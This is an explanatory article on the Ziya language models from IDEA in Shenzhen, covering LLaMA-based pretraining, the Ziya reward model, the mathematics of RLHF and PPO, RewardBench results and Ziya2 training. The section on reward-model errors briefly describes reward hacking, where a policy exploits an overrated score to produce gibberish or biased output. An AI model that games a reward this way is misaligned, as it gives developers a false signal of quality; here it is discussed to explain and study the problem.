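# Ziya reward models and RLHF training for Chinese language models at IDEA

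## What IDEA released and how training on human feedback works

Ziya is a series of general-purpose language models from the International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA), a research institute in Shenzhen. Its first chat model, Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1, appeared in May 2023. It works in Chinese and English and has 13 billion parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. IDEA trained it partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that a model of human preferences scores highly. IDEA also published a scoring model of this kind, Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward. Most public information about both models comes from their model cards, the description pages that developers publish with a model's files.

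### IDEA, CCNL and Fengshenbang

IDEA's research centre for Cognitive Computing and Natural Language (CCNL) built Ziya. CCNL runs an open-source programme called Fengshenbang, "the list of gods", after the roll of deities in the classic novel *Fengshen Yanyi*. Harry Shum, IDEA's founding chairman, announced the programme at the institute's conference on 22 November 2021, according to the project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Fengshenbang-LM*. Each series of models is named after a character in the novel. Erlangshen models handle language understanding, Wenzhong models generate text, and the general models are named after the strategist Jiang Ziya.

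*Fengshenbang 1.0* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for the programme. English-language work dominated large pretrained models while Chinese lagged for lack of shared resources, and many users didn't have the computing power to make full use of such models. CCNL responded with a library of pretrained Chinese models (49 by the time of the paper), a software framework for adapting them and a benchmark for comparing them. The README adds a working rule that anyone who needs a new model should take the closest existing open one, train it further and release the result, so that each team uses as little computation as possible and the shared pool of models grows.

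### Building on LLaMA

Ziya follows that rule but starts from a foreign model, Meta's LLaMA. In early 2023, CCNL had no model of its own at the right size, since its largest Wenzhong text generator had 3.5 billion parameters. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of mostly English models whose weights researchers could obtain, and the 13-billion-parameter version was nearly four times as large. In a later article on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, about the successor model Ziya2, the developers explained that ChatGPT and similar models were closed, that pretraining from scratch is very expensive, and that continuing from an already trained model is more efficient. Presumably they reasoned the same way in the spring.

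LLaMA was a poor fit for Chinese, though. A language model works on tokens, the units into which a tokenizer cuts text, and LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens includes fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. The tokenizer spells out any other character as several single-byte tokens, usually three, so Chinese text becomes longer and slower to process. CCNL added several thousand common characters and arrived at a vocabulary of 39,410, a figure from the model card of IDEA-CCNL's *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1*. (The card has "7k+" additions in its Chinese text and 8,000 in its English text. Subtraction gives 7,410, and 8,000 may be the count before CCNL took out characters that LLaMA already had.)

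A new token has no learned meaning at first, so the team continued LLaMA's pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The English text came from OpenWebText, books, Wikipedia and code, and the Chinese from the WuDao corpus and an in-house collection. Removing duplicates, low-quality pages and sensitive topics left 125 billion tokens, of which training used 110 billion. The run took eight days on 160 Nvidia A100 processors, which is consistent with the speed IDEA-CCNL reports, 118 trillion operations per second on each processor. At that speed, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token implies a little over five days of uninterrupted running, and the team also mentions machine crashes, software bugs and sudden jumps in the training loss.

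CCNL measured the effect before any chat training and published the scores with its *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-Pretrain-v1*. On CCNL's Chinese multiple-choice questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 30% to 44% in geography, from 34% to 42% in history and from 23% to 32% in biology. In mathematics it rose only from 29% to 31%, and with five worked examples in the prompt it did not change. The extra Chinese text seems to have improved the model's knowledge more than its reasoning. Most English scores held or rose slightly, but the score for answering questions from a supplied passage fell from 0.591 to 0.528, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell from 0.326 to 0.249.

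### The releases

| Date | Release | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 May 2023 (first commit); weights probably uploaded by 25 May | Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward | Reward model |
| 17 May 2023 (announced) | Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1 | First chat model, trained with RLHF |
| 7 June 2023 (weights uploaded) | Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1.1 | Revision of the first chat model |
| 16 October 2023 | Ziya2-13B-Chat | Chat model on a new base, also trained with RLHF |

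The reward model's release date is the hardest to establish. The card of IDEA-CCNL's *Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward* is undated. IDEA-CCNL made the first commit (a logged change to the files) on 8 May 2023, but a repository can stay private for weeks after that. The weights came in several batches, and IDEA-CCNL added the last with the third numbered change request. A team member, Zimix (2023), opened the ninth, *Update README.md*, on 25 May, so the weights were very probably in place by then, but the day the public could first download them is unknown.

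The README dates the announcement of the chat model Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1 to 17 May. On 30 May Qianguo (2023), in *Upload 15 files*, proposed replacing its parameters with the differences between Ziya's and LLaMA's, so the 17 May files may have been complete weights. The parameters of *Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1.1* (2023) were uploaded on 7 June, and IDEA-CCNL credits that version's gains to a different mix of fine-tuning data and a better reinforcement learning strategy. Alibaba Cloud's *IDEA研究院Ziya2-13B首发魔搭社区(含社区推理微调最佳实践教程)* reports the October release of Ziya2-13B-Chat and its base model by CCNL. The base model is LLaMA 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, trained on a further 700 billion tokens.

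### From examples to preferences

IDEA put all three chat models through a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning, then trained them against a reward model. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a widely read 2022 introduction, counts pretraining as the first step and treats supervised fine-tuning as optional.

A pretrained model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question is sometimes another question. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts with good answers, still by next-token prediction, until it routinely answers. SFT only teaches the model to imitate. A person or another model has to write every answer, and the training gives no signal about which of two passable answers is better. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier for both people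 and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and the next stage relies on this.

For the reward model, annotators look at several answers to the same prompt and rank them. They could give marks out of ten instead, but as Hugging Face explains, different people use such scales differently and the marks come out noisy. A ranking of four answers breaks down into six pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The reward model is typically a language model itself, with its last layer exchanged for one that outputs a single number. The standard loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

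L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other answer. The reward model's score for answer y to prompt x is r(x, y), and log is the natural logarithm. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so σ of the score difference is the model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers y⁺. If both answers score the same, the estimate is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the estimate is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Pairs the model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the largest effect on its parameters during training.

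The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so this training doesn't ensure that a score means the same thing from one prompt to the next. IDEA-CCNL found this in practice and warns that a correct solution to a maths problem and a good piece of writing may get quite different rewards.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

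Now the chat model itself changes. In this stage it goes by the name of policy, and the algorithm that adjusts it is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy's parameters move so as to raise the average, over many prompts and over the policy's own answers, of:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, π(y|x) is the policy's probability of answer y given prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability of the same answer under the starting model, usually a frozen copy from the end of SFT. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

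In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The starting model is used only to compute the probability of the same text, which gives the penalty. PPO then makes answers that did better than expected more likely and the rest less likely. Moving a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value at the start of the round does not improve the objective further. This keeps individual updates small, while the β term limits how far the policy drifts over the whole run.

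### Why the reward model's errors matter

No person looks at the answers during PPO. The reward model stands in for the judgement of people who, in Ziya's case, ranked tens of thousands of items beforehand. That makes it important for alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people actually want. Lambert describes preference data as a proxy, needed because nobody can write human values down as a single function to optimize. The proxy is rough, because a preferred answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

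An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and reinforcement learning treats the two cases alike. The mathematics shows how badly this can go. For a given reward model, the policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

That is, the ideal policy π* multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score (the sign ∝ means "proportional to"). If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, that answer's probability grows by an extra factor of e^(1/β) relative to a fairly scored answer. This factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Tuning β changes the effect of scoring errors without making the reward model more accurate. With a weak penalty, a small error can lead the policy to give the overrated answer habitually. A strong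 penalty prevents that by keeping the policy close to where it began, but the policy then learns less from the feedback.

Hugging Face notes that, in extreme cases, a policy trained without the penalty can start producing gibberish that still earns a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. Milder forms are harder to spot because the output looks fine. Lambert lists length, formatting habits and flattery among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models. The problem also tends to grow during training, because the reward model learned from earlier models' answers and the policy's answers become less like them. Lambert therefore advises collecting preferences on the output of the model being trained, or of a closely related one.

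IDEA-CCNL said one purpose of the feedback training was to reduce "hallucinations", meaning confident false statements, and the base model's TruthfulQA score had already slipped. Yet IDEA-CCNL concedes that its released reward model has difficulty judging whether factual answers are correct and is unreliable on answers of similar quality. If the chat models were trained with this reward model or a similar one, the scores alone did little to favor true answers over equally fluent false ones.

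## How the Ziya reward model was built and how well it judges answers

Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward was trained to score answers using 43,790 preference rankings. IDEA-CCNL labelled 40,190 of them in-house and took the other 3,600 from four public datasets, after what it describes as strict filtering. In OASST1, from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, contributors wrote conversations and ranked each other's replies. Anthropic's HH-RLHF records which of two replies paid workers found more helpful or less harmful. OpenAI's webgpt_comparisons has similar comparisons of answers to questions that call for a web search. The rankings in GPT-4-LLM come from OpenAI's GPT-4, so a little of the feedback used to train Ziya may be machine-generated rather than human. IDEA kept very little of the public data, since the Anthropic set alone has about 170,000 comparisons.

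Outsiders can't say much about the quality of these data because IDEA-CCNL doesn't report who the annotators were, what instructions they followed or how often they agreed. Its repository holds the finished weights but not the rankings or the training code. The count is also ambiguous, because one item could be a single pair of answers or a longer list that yields several pairs. IDEA-CCNL doesn't report the split between languages either. Both of its worked examples are in Chinese, while the Anthropic and OpenAI datasets are in English. If the in-house rankings were all Chinese, English made up at most 8% of the data for a model that IDEA presents as bilingual.

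IDEA also did not report the model's preference accuracy on rankings held back from training, meaning the share of answer pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. An accuracy figure would mean little without the rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. For older test sets from Anthropic and OpenAI, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the highest achievable accuracy at 60 to 70%, because the people who labelled them often disagreed. An accuracy of 68% would be excellent on those test sets but mediocre on rankings that all the annotators agreed on.

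### From text to a score

IDEA-CCNL says that the reward model is based on "the Ziya-LLaMA model". The Ziya-LLaMA chat models it released have 13 billion parameters, but the reward model's weights total 26.43 gigabytes, or 6.61 billion parameters at four bytes each, so it must have been built from a smaller model. LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter version is exactly this size with its original vocabulary and a last layer that outputs a single number. The larger vocabulary of the 13-billion-parameter chat model would have added about 0.12 gigabytes. The reward model therefore probably uses LLaMA's original tokenizer, which is inefficient for Chinese.

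IDEA's sample code joins the prompt and the answer into one text, with "Human:" before the prompt and, after a blank line, "Assistant:" before the answer, much as in Anthropic's dataset. The tokenizer turns this text into tokens, adds an end-of-text token and drops whatever exceeds 1,024 tokens. The network then processes the whole sequence and returns one number, which may be negative.

The 1,024-token limit can distort a score. Chinese text takes one to three tokens per character, so it reaches the limit somewhere between roughly 340 and 1,000 characters. The model receives only the text up to that point, so a long but complete answer looks unfinished, and IDEA-CCNL reports that the model gives unfinished answers low scores. A developer could raise the limit, but how the model would behave on longer texts is unknown.

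### IDEA's own examples

The main example is a request, in Chinese, to name one kind of air pollution. IDEA-CCNL scored four answers:

| Answer | Score | Estimated chance that a person prefers the good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good: exhaust from burning fossil fuels, with the pollutants and their harms | 0.76 | – |
| The same text with "sulfur dioxide" four times in a row | −1.36 | 0.89 |
| A description of water pollution | −2.99 | 0.98 |
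| The good answer, cut off in the middle of its list | −1.82 | 0.93 |

The last column applies the pairwise formula from the previous section. The good answer scores 0.76 − (−1.36) = 2.12 points higher than the repetitive one, and σ(2.12) is 0.89. This assumes that IDEA trained the model with the standard pairwise loss, which IDEA doesn't state. The assumption is reasonable because *Learning Evaluation Models from Large Language Models for Sequence Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes that loss as the current method for reward models. The 0.89 is only the model's implied estimate of how often people would prefer the good answer, and nobody has published a check of it against people's actual choices.

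The repetitive answer differs from the good one only in three extra mentions of sulfur dioxide, which lowered its score by 2.12 points. The truncated answer is the opening of the good one, so its loss of 2.58 points comes from the missing ending. The water-pollution answer is both off-topic and muddled (it includes "phosphorus bacteria" among the causes), and either fault could explain its low score.

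The model also sensibly ranks four answers to a second prompt, which asks for a poem in classical style thanking a teacher. A regular four-line poem scores 2.76, and a clumsy one in the same form scores 1.21. Modern free verse that expresses gratitude but ignores the requested form scores −0.20. Classical-looking lines about old age that never mention a teacher score −2.19. Under the same formula, the best poem beats the other three with probabilities of 0.82, 0.95 and 0.99, in that order.

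The two examples also show that scores can't be compared across different kinds of task, a limit IDEA acknowledges. The clumsy poem scored 1.21, higher than the good answer about air pollution, which scored 0.76. A developer who trained only on answers scoring above 1 would keep the poem and discard the explanation.

Wang and colleagues attribute this kind of problem to the form of the data, arguing that rankings teach a model to compare texts but not to evaluate a text by itself. They had ChatGPT label machine-written texts, trained small evaluation models on the labels, and found star ratings more effective than rankings. But when they pooled ratings from ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, the correlation with human judgments of summaries fell from 0.442 to 0.397. They suspect that the two models used the scale differently. Human raters also use scales differently, so IDEA's choice of rankings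 was defensible.

IDEA chose both examples, and the model judges both correctly. The faults in the answers are easy to see without knowing the subject. Neither example includes a fluent answer with a wrong fact in it, and IDEA says its model has trouble with factual errors.

### The RewardBench results

RewardBench, a benchmark that Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2024, provided an independent test of the Ziya reward model. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and people have checked that the chosen answer is better. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores higher. Since the test only compares scores for the same prompt, it doesn't penalize a model for using different scales on different tasks.

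The version of June 2024 gives these accuracies, in percent, for Ziya and for the highest-scoring model overall:

| Section | What the pairs contrast | Pairs | Ziya | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Clearly better and clearly worse answers | 358 | 86.9 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | Close calls and trick pairs | 456 | 46.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | Refusals and compliance | 740 | 60.2 | 92.2 |
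| Reasoning | Correct and faulty maths or code | 1,431 | 57.7 | 97.3 |
| Prior sets | Pairs from older preference datasets | about 17,200 | 64.6 | 74.3 |
| Overall | Average, with prior sets at half weight | | 62.9 | 89.0 |

Ziya ranked 56th of 81 models. Many of the models above it had newer and better base models. For example, ArmoRM is barely larger than Ziya but builds on Meta's Llama 3, which came out a year after Ziya. Models from Ziya's own year make a fairer comparison. OpenAssistant's 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.2, slightly less than Ziya. Peking University's Beaver project used separate models to judge helpfulness and harm, which scored 45.4 and 59.8, although a test of overall judgment doesn't suit models built to judge only one quality.

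The Chat result fits IDEA's claim that the model recognizes plainly bad output. A simple preference for longer text doesn't seem to explain it, because Ziya got 84.2% right in one group of 95 pairs where the chosen and rejected answers come from two models with almost the same average answer length.

Accuracy drops as the answers get closer in quality, as IDEA had warned. RewardBench includes pairs from MT-Bench, a chat test in which GPT-4 marks answers out of ten. Where the marks were 10 and 1, Ziya scored the better answer higher in 26 of 28 pairs. With a 9 against marks from 2 to 5, it did so in 32 of 40. With a 7 or 8 against a 5 or 6, it managed 23 of 37, which is few enough to be luck. (Elsewhere in the paper the last figure is 25 of 37, which makes the Chat Hard score 46.5.)

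Ziya's results on the trick pairs in Chat Hard are more worrying. The rejected answers in these pairs look good but don't do what the prompt asked, often because they answer a slightly different instruction. Ziya got about 110 of the 319 pairs right, or 34%. Random guessing would get half right, so something about the wrong answers must have raised their scores. IDEA-CCNL says that its model can detect a failure to follow instructions, and the muddled answer about water pollution did get a low score, but a polished answer to the wrong question apparently often doesn't. Starling-RM-7B, a later reward model with a much better overall score, did no better on Chat Hard.

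The Reasoning score of 57.7 averages two very different results. On code, Ziya scored the correct program above the buggy one about 77% of the time, even though the two often differ by only one or two tokens. On maths, it was right in only 38% of 447 pairs. Style is a more likely explanation for this gap than a model that can spot small bugs in six programming languages but judges maths worse than chance. The two programs in a code pair look nearly identical, whereas the maths pairs set a reference solution against a wrong one written by a version of GPT-4. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of such pairs may contain misleading cues, and several models that ranked above Ziya also scored below 50% on maths. The 38% is therefore weak evidence about Ziya's mathematical ability, and better evidence that a correct result didn't outweigh presentation in its scoring. Reinforcement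 learning would pass that weakness on to the policy.

### A lean towards compliance

The Safety section tests for two opposite mistakes: favoring a harmful answer over a refusal, and favoring a refusal when the request was harmless. An average can hide which mistake a model makes, so the separate scores are more informative.

| Type of prompt | Better answer | Ziya's accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
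| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 39.0 |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 69.0 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refusal | 61.0 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Harmless reply | 33.8 |
| XSTest, safe prompts with alarming words | Helpful answer | 90.4 |

(Weighted by the number of prompts, as the paper describes, these parts average 64.1 rather than the published 60.2. The pattern is the same either way.)

Ziya scored the harmful text higher than the refusal for 61 of the 100 dangerous requests and for about two-thirds of the Do-Not-Answer questions, which a responsible model should decline. It was right on 90.4% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about "killing" a computer process. Lambert and colleagues therefore list it among the models that tend to choose compliance, although it scored refusals higher than offensive material most of the time.

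The training may explain some of this. IDEA-CCNL says that the model gives low scores to answers that don't follow the instruction, and a refusal literally doesn't. Unless annotators saw many dangerous prompts and ranked refusals first, the model probably didn't learn to treat refusals as an exception. The Anthropic data that IDEA used includes harmlessness comparisons, but IDEA took few outside rankings and doesn't say how many were about harmlessness. On Anthropic's harmlessness test, which doesn't count towards the overall score, Ziya was right 47.3% of the time.

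PPO with this reward model would more often push the chat model to answer prompts like the dangerous ones than to refuse them. That is a serious flaw if the reward model is the only safeguard. Developers can also put a separate filter around a chat model, and Lambert and colleagues caution that their test may be unfair to reward models meant for such a system.

### What the scores are worth now

RewardBench tests only English, which is one of Ziya's two languages and quite possibly the weaker one. The first large benchmarks for Chinese reward models came later. Lambert and colleagues also left open whether a higher score on their benchmark leads to a better chat model after reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2*, the paper on the benchmark's successor, notes that better evaluation has not made reward models correspondingly more useful in practice.

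Ziya was an early open model, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. The highest RewardBench score that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* is 93.8, for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. They leave out the prior sets; calculated the same way, Ziya's published section scores average 62.7. Because the top scores are now so close to the maximum, researchers have moved to harder tests. Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of its 1,865 cases have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% on those cases. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists a RewardBench 2 score of 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model of roughly Ziya's size.

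Another test, RM-Bench, measures whether reward models favor style over content, as Ziya did on the trick pairs. Strong reward models still had this weakness well after 2023. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results in which an updated version of the Skywork model with 27 billion parameters gets only 42.1% of the hardest pairs right. The best model listed there, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, reaches 93.5% on those pairs and 96.0% overall. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs, about 900 times the number of rankings that IDEA had for Ziya.

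## How Ziya's chat models were trained on feedback

### Five million examples, from easy to hard

Before any reinforcement learning, CCNL fine-tuned Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1 on about 5.3 million examples. IDEA-CCNL lists five groups:

| Type of example | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions and answers from BELLE, Alpaca, Alpaca-GPT4 and similar datasets | about 2 million |
| Chinese-English translation, including classical Chinese | 2 million |
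| Reasoning, from maths word problems to civil-service essay questions | 500,000 |
| Conversations with several turns, including role play | 500,000 |
| Code, including LeetCode programming exercises | 300,000 |

The first group comes from Self-Instruct, a method that gives a language model a few sample tasks and has it generate more, along with answers. Other AI models therefore generated about 38% of the data, plus some of the conversations. IDEA-CCNL says that people selected and checked all the datasets, but it is very unlikely that someone read every example, since at a minute each that would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

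IDEA-CCNL used a large model to help sort the examples by difficulty, then fine-tuned on them in several stages, starting with the easy ones. This approach, called curriculum learning, is meant to prepare a model for harder tasks by training it on simpler ones first. IDEA-CCNL doesn't name the model it used for sorting. It also doesn't compare the result with training in random order, so it's unclear whether the ordering helped.

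### Four additions to PPO

IDEA-CCNL calls the next stage Human-Feedback Training. Its main method was PPO with a reward model, which IDEA-CCNL combined with four other methods to make up for PPO's weaknesses and speed up training. IDEA-CCNL doesn't specify the weaknesses, but Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, name two that were widely recognized at the time. The reward model is imperfect, and the optimization is hard to get right.

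The model card does not define **human-feedback fine-tuning**. The name most likely refers to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers that people rated highly. This method is simple and stable, but it discards the badly rated answers. Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained only on good answers may not learn to recognize and correct bad ones.

Their remedy, **chain-of-hindsight fine-tuning**, puts a worse and a better answer to the same prompt into one training text, with "Bad" before the first and "Good" before the second. The model learns by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but only the answer tokens count towards the loss. When it predicts the better answer, it has the worse one in its context and can learn from the difference. After training, adding the label "Good" to the user's prompt steers the model towards the kind of answer that followed that label in training.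 The two answers are often nearly identical, so the model could rely on copying the first. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hide up to 5% of the preceding tokens during training.

Chain of hindsight needs no reward model or newly generated answers during training, and CCNL could have reused its existing preference rankings for it. Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and had 75 people compare the results. On average across accuracy, coherence and coverage, the raters preferred the chain-of-hindsight summary in 45.3% of comparisons and the PPO summary in 30.8%, and called the rest ties. The result is respectable, but Liu and colleagues also trained the PPO model used in the comparison. It is also weak evidence about Ziya, because CCNL used the method in addition to PPO rather than in place of it.

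**AI feedback** replaces the human judge with a model. In the best-known version, which Anthropic described in 2022, a language model compares two answers against a written principle, and its choices become preference data. The reward model's training set already included a small number of GPT-4's rankings, but IDEA-CCNL doesn't explain whether "AI feedback" refers to those or to something else.

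**A rule-based reward system** adds or subtracts reward according to explicit rules. A rule might penalize an answer that repeats itself, or check the final number in a maths solution. OpenAI used a related method for GPT-4, with classifiers that rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Such rules could have offset the faults that RewardBench later found in the released reward model, which often preferred wrong maths solutions and harmful answers, but it is unknown whether CCNL's rules covered either. Automatic checks have since become much more important. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that by 2024 the open recipes ended with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify.

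IDEA-CCNL names these four methods but doesn't detail how it used any of them. The card gives no data quantities, no weights for combining the methods with PPO, and no ablations (runs with one component left out to measure its contribution). Other teams therefore can't reproduce the training, and nobody outside IDEA can tell whether chain of hindsight, for example, made Ziya better or worse.

### PPO on eight graphics cards

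CCNL wrote its own training framework, which it says can train all the parameters of the 13-billion-parameter model on as few as eight Nvidia A100 processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each. The total, 320 gigabytes, is little memory for PPO on a model of this size.

PPO usually keeps four models in memory, while supervised fine-tuning keeps one. The four are the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and a value model. The value model predicts how much reward an answer will get, and PPO compares the actual reward with this prediction. The policy and the value model are both trained, and a model in training takes up about eight times as much memory as a frozen one of the same size. With the common Adam optimizer, each trained parameter needs two bytes for its value, two for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and twelve for a more precise copy and two running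 averages. A frozen parameter needs only the two bytes for its value.

The figures below are a rough estimate and do not come from IDEA. They assume that the value model and the reward model are both the size of Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Bytes per parameter | Memory (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | 13.0 | 16 | 208 |
| Value model | 6.6 | 16 | 106 |
| Starting model | 13.0 | 2 | 26 |
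| Reward model | 6.6 | 2 | 13 |
| Total | | | 353 |

The models alone would exceed the eight cards' memory by about 33 gigabytes. The policy also needs memory to store intermediate results for every token of an answer it is writing. For a model with LLaMA's dimensions, these take about 1.7 gigabytes per answer at 2,048 tokens, the longest text LLaMA can handle, and PPO generates many answers at once.

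The claim is still credible, because there are ways to save memory. If the framework moved the twelve bytes of optimizer data per parameter into the computer's ordinary memory, the models would take up only about 118 gigabytes on the cards, though training would be slower. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) reports PPO on a different 13-billion-parameter model in 10.8 hours with eight of the same cards. That task was lighter, because the reward model had only 350 million parameters and answers were 256 tokens long.

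Many teams reduced PPO's memory use with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that PPO with LoRA uses less memory than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Without such savings, they said, PPO uses more than three times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning, which they considered infeasible for most practitioners. IDEA-CCNL specifies full-parameter training, so it didn't use LoRA. The framework requires at least eight cards, but IDEA-CCNL doesn't report how many it used for Ziya or how long the run took.

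Each run used an experience pool of more than 100,000 samples. In PPO, a sample is normally a prompt with the policy's answer and the accompanying scores. This size was ordinary for the time, as Yao and colleagues' benchmark run used about 132,000 prompts with one answer each.

CCNL also did not limit the length of answers during PPO, so that rewards for long texts would be accurate. Because the released reward model gives unfinished answers low scores, a policy whose long answers were always cut off would learn to generate short ones. Removing the limit slows training, because a model generates one token at a time. In Yao and colleagues' setup, generating answers was only about 20% of the computation but could take a large part of the running time.

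If CCNL kept the 1,024-token cutoff from the reward model's sample code, however, the ending of a long answer would have no effect on the reward. Unlimited length could serve its stated purpose only if the reward model used in training accepted longer texts.

### What changed in version 1.1

IDEA-CCNL reports that Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1.1 answers questions more accurately, is better at maths and is safer, and illustrates the gains with a chart. It gives no details of the new data mix or the new reinforcement learning strategy. Without a version that has only one of these changes, we can't tell how much each contributed. The maths gains, at least, could easily have come from a larger share of maths examples.

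### A smaller, filtered dataset for Ziya2

CCNL used far fewer examples for Ziya2-13B-Chat. According to the model's card, Fengshenbang's *Ziya2-13B-Chat*, the team started with 20 million instructions and expanded the collection with Evol-Instruct, a technique in which a language model rewrites instructions to make them harder or more varied. A reward model then selected 300,000 high-quality samples, covering question answering, reasoning, code, writing, safety and other tasks.

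Because a reward model filters the fine-tuning data, it influences the chat model well before PPO begins. If it overrates a certain style, the filter keeps too many examples of that style, and reinforcement learning may then reward the style again. Fengshenbang doesn't identify the reward model used as a filter or explain how the team set the cutoff.

CCNL added "knowledge-enhanced" examples, in which a search component finds text relevant to the instruction and places it in the prompt. The card's introduction lists 400,000 of these on top of the 300,000 general examples, but its detailed description lists about 100,000, for a total of about 400,000 examples of both kinds. The introduction probably gives the total by mistake. With either count, the new dataset was less than a seventh the size of the one for v1.

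CCNL fine-tuned Ziya2-13B-Chat from an earlier checkpoint than the released base model, saved after 300 billion tokens of training. *Ziya2-13B-Base* describes the released model as LLaMA 2 with 650 billion tokens of further training. *Ziya2* (Gan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figure for the first of three training stages and more than 700 billion for all three. The released model's results therefore don't describe the model from which the chat model was made. In particular, its score of 68% on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, owes much to a final stage of maths training that came after the earlier checkpoint.

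### The second reward model

CCNL collected tens of thousands of new preference labels and trained a reward model on them, starting from Ziya2-13B-Base. This model is about twice the size of the one it released in May. Fengshenbang also reports its preference accuracy, which IDEA had not done for the earlier model:

| Task | Preference accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Daily writing | 82.3 |
| Role play | 77.6 |
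| Daily questions | 76.8 |
| Knowledge questions | 76.7 |
| Story writing | 75.1 |
| Task-based writing | 72.7 |
| Safety | 72.0 |

The unweighted average is 76.2%. That would be a good result on new data, since annotators often disagree. But Fengshenbang doesn't report whether CCNL kept these pairs out of training. If the model was trained on them, the figures are too high. The number of pairs isn't reported either, so the gap between 72.0% and 72.7% may be due to chance.

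The reward model is least accurate on safety, where errors have serious consequences. It scored the wrong answer higher in 28% of the safety pairs. The earlier model's RewardBench safety score comes from different pairs, so comparing the two scores wouldn't measure how much CCNL improved.

The 82.3% for daily writing is surprisingly high for a matter of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched for length and factual accuracy. Standard reward models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. The test covered creative rather than everyday writing and didn't include CCNL's model, but the contrast suggests that many of CCNL's pairs differed in something more obvious than style, such as errors, missing content or length.

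CCNL used this reward model to train all the chat model's parameters by reinforcement learning, in a framework it calls Fengshen-RLHF, which is probably the in-house framework from the spring or a successor. Fengshenbang doesn't mention chain of hindsight or the other additions, and it doesn't name the algorithm, though PPO is the obvious candidate. Gan and colleagues' paper covers only the base model and lists the alignment of Ziya2-Chat as future work, although the chat model was already public. By contrast, *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) is devoted to how the Chinese company Zhipu AI collected preferences, trained a reward model and optimized its chat model.

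### What human raters preferred

Fengshenbang reports two comparisons in which people judged answers side by side:

| Ziya2-13B-Chat against | Better (%) | Worse (%) | Same (%) | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziya-LLaMA-13B-v1.1 | 53.2 | 20.3 | 26.5 | 66.5 |
| The same model before RLHF | 37.5 | 20.8 | 41.7 | 58.4 |

The win rate counts a tie as half a win. In the second row, raters preferred the new model in 37.5% of comparisons, preferred the old one in 20.8% and saw no difference in the other 41.7%. The win rate is therefore 37.5 + 41.7/2 = 58.35, which rounds to 58.4. Leaving out the ties would raise it to 64.3%.

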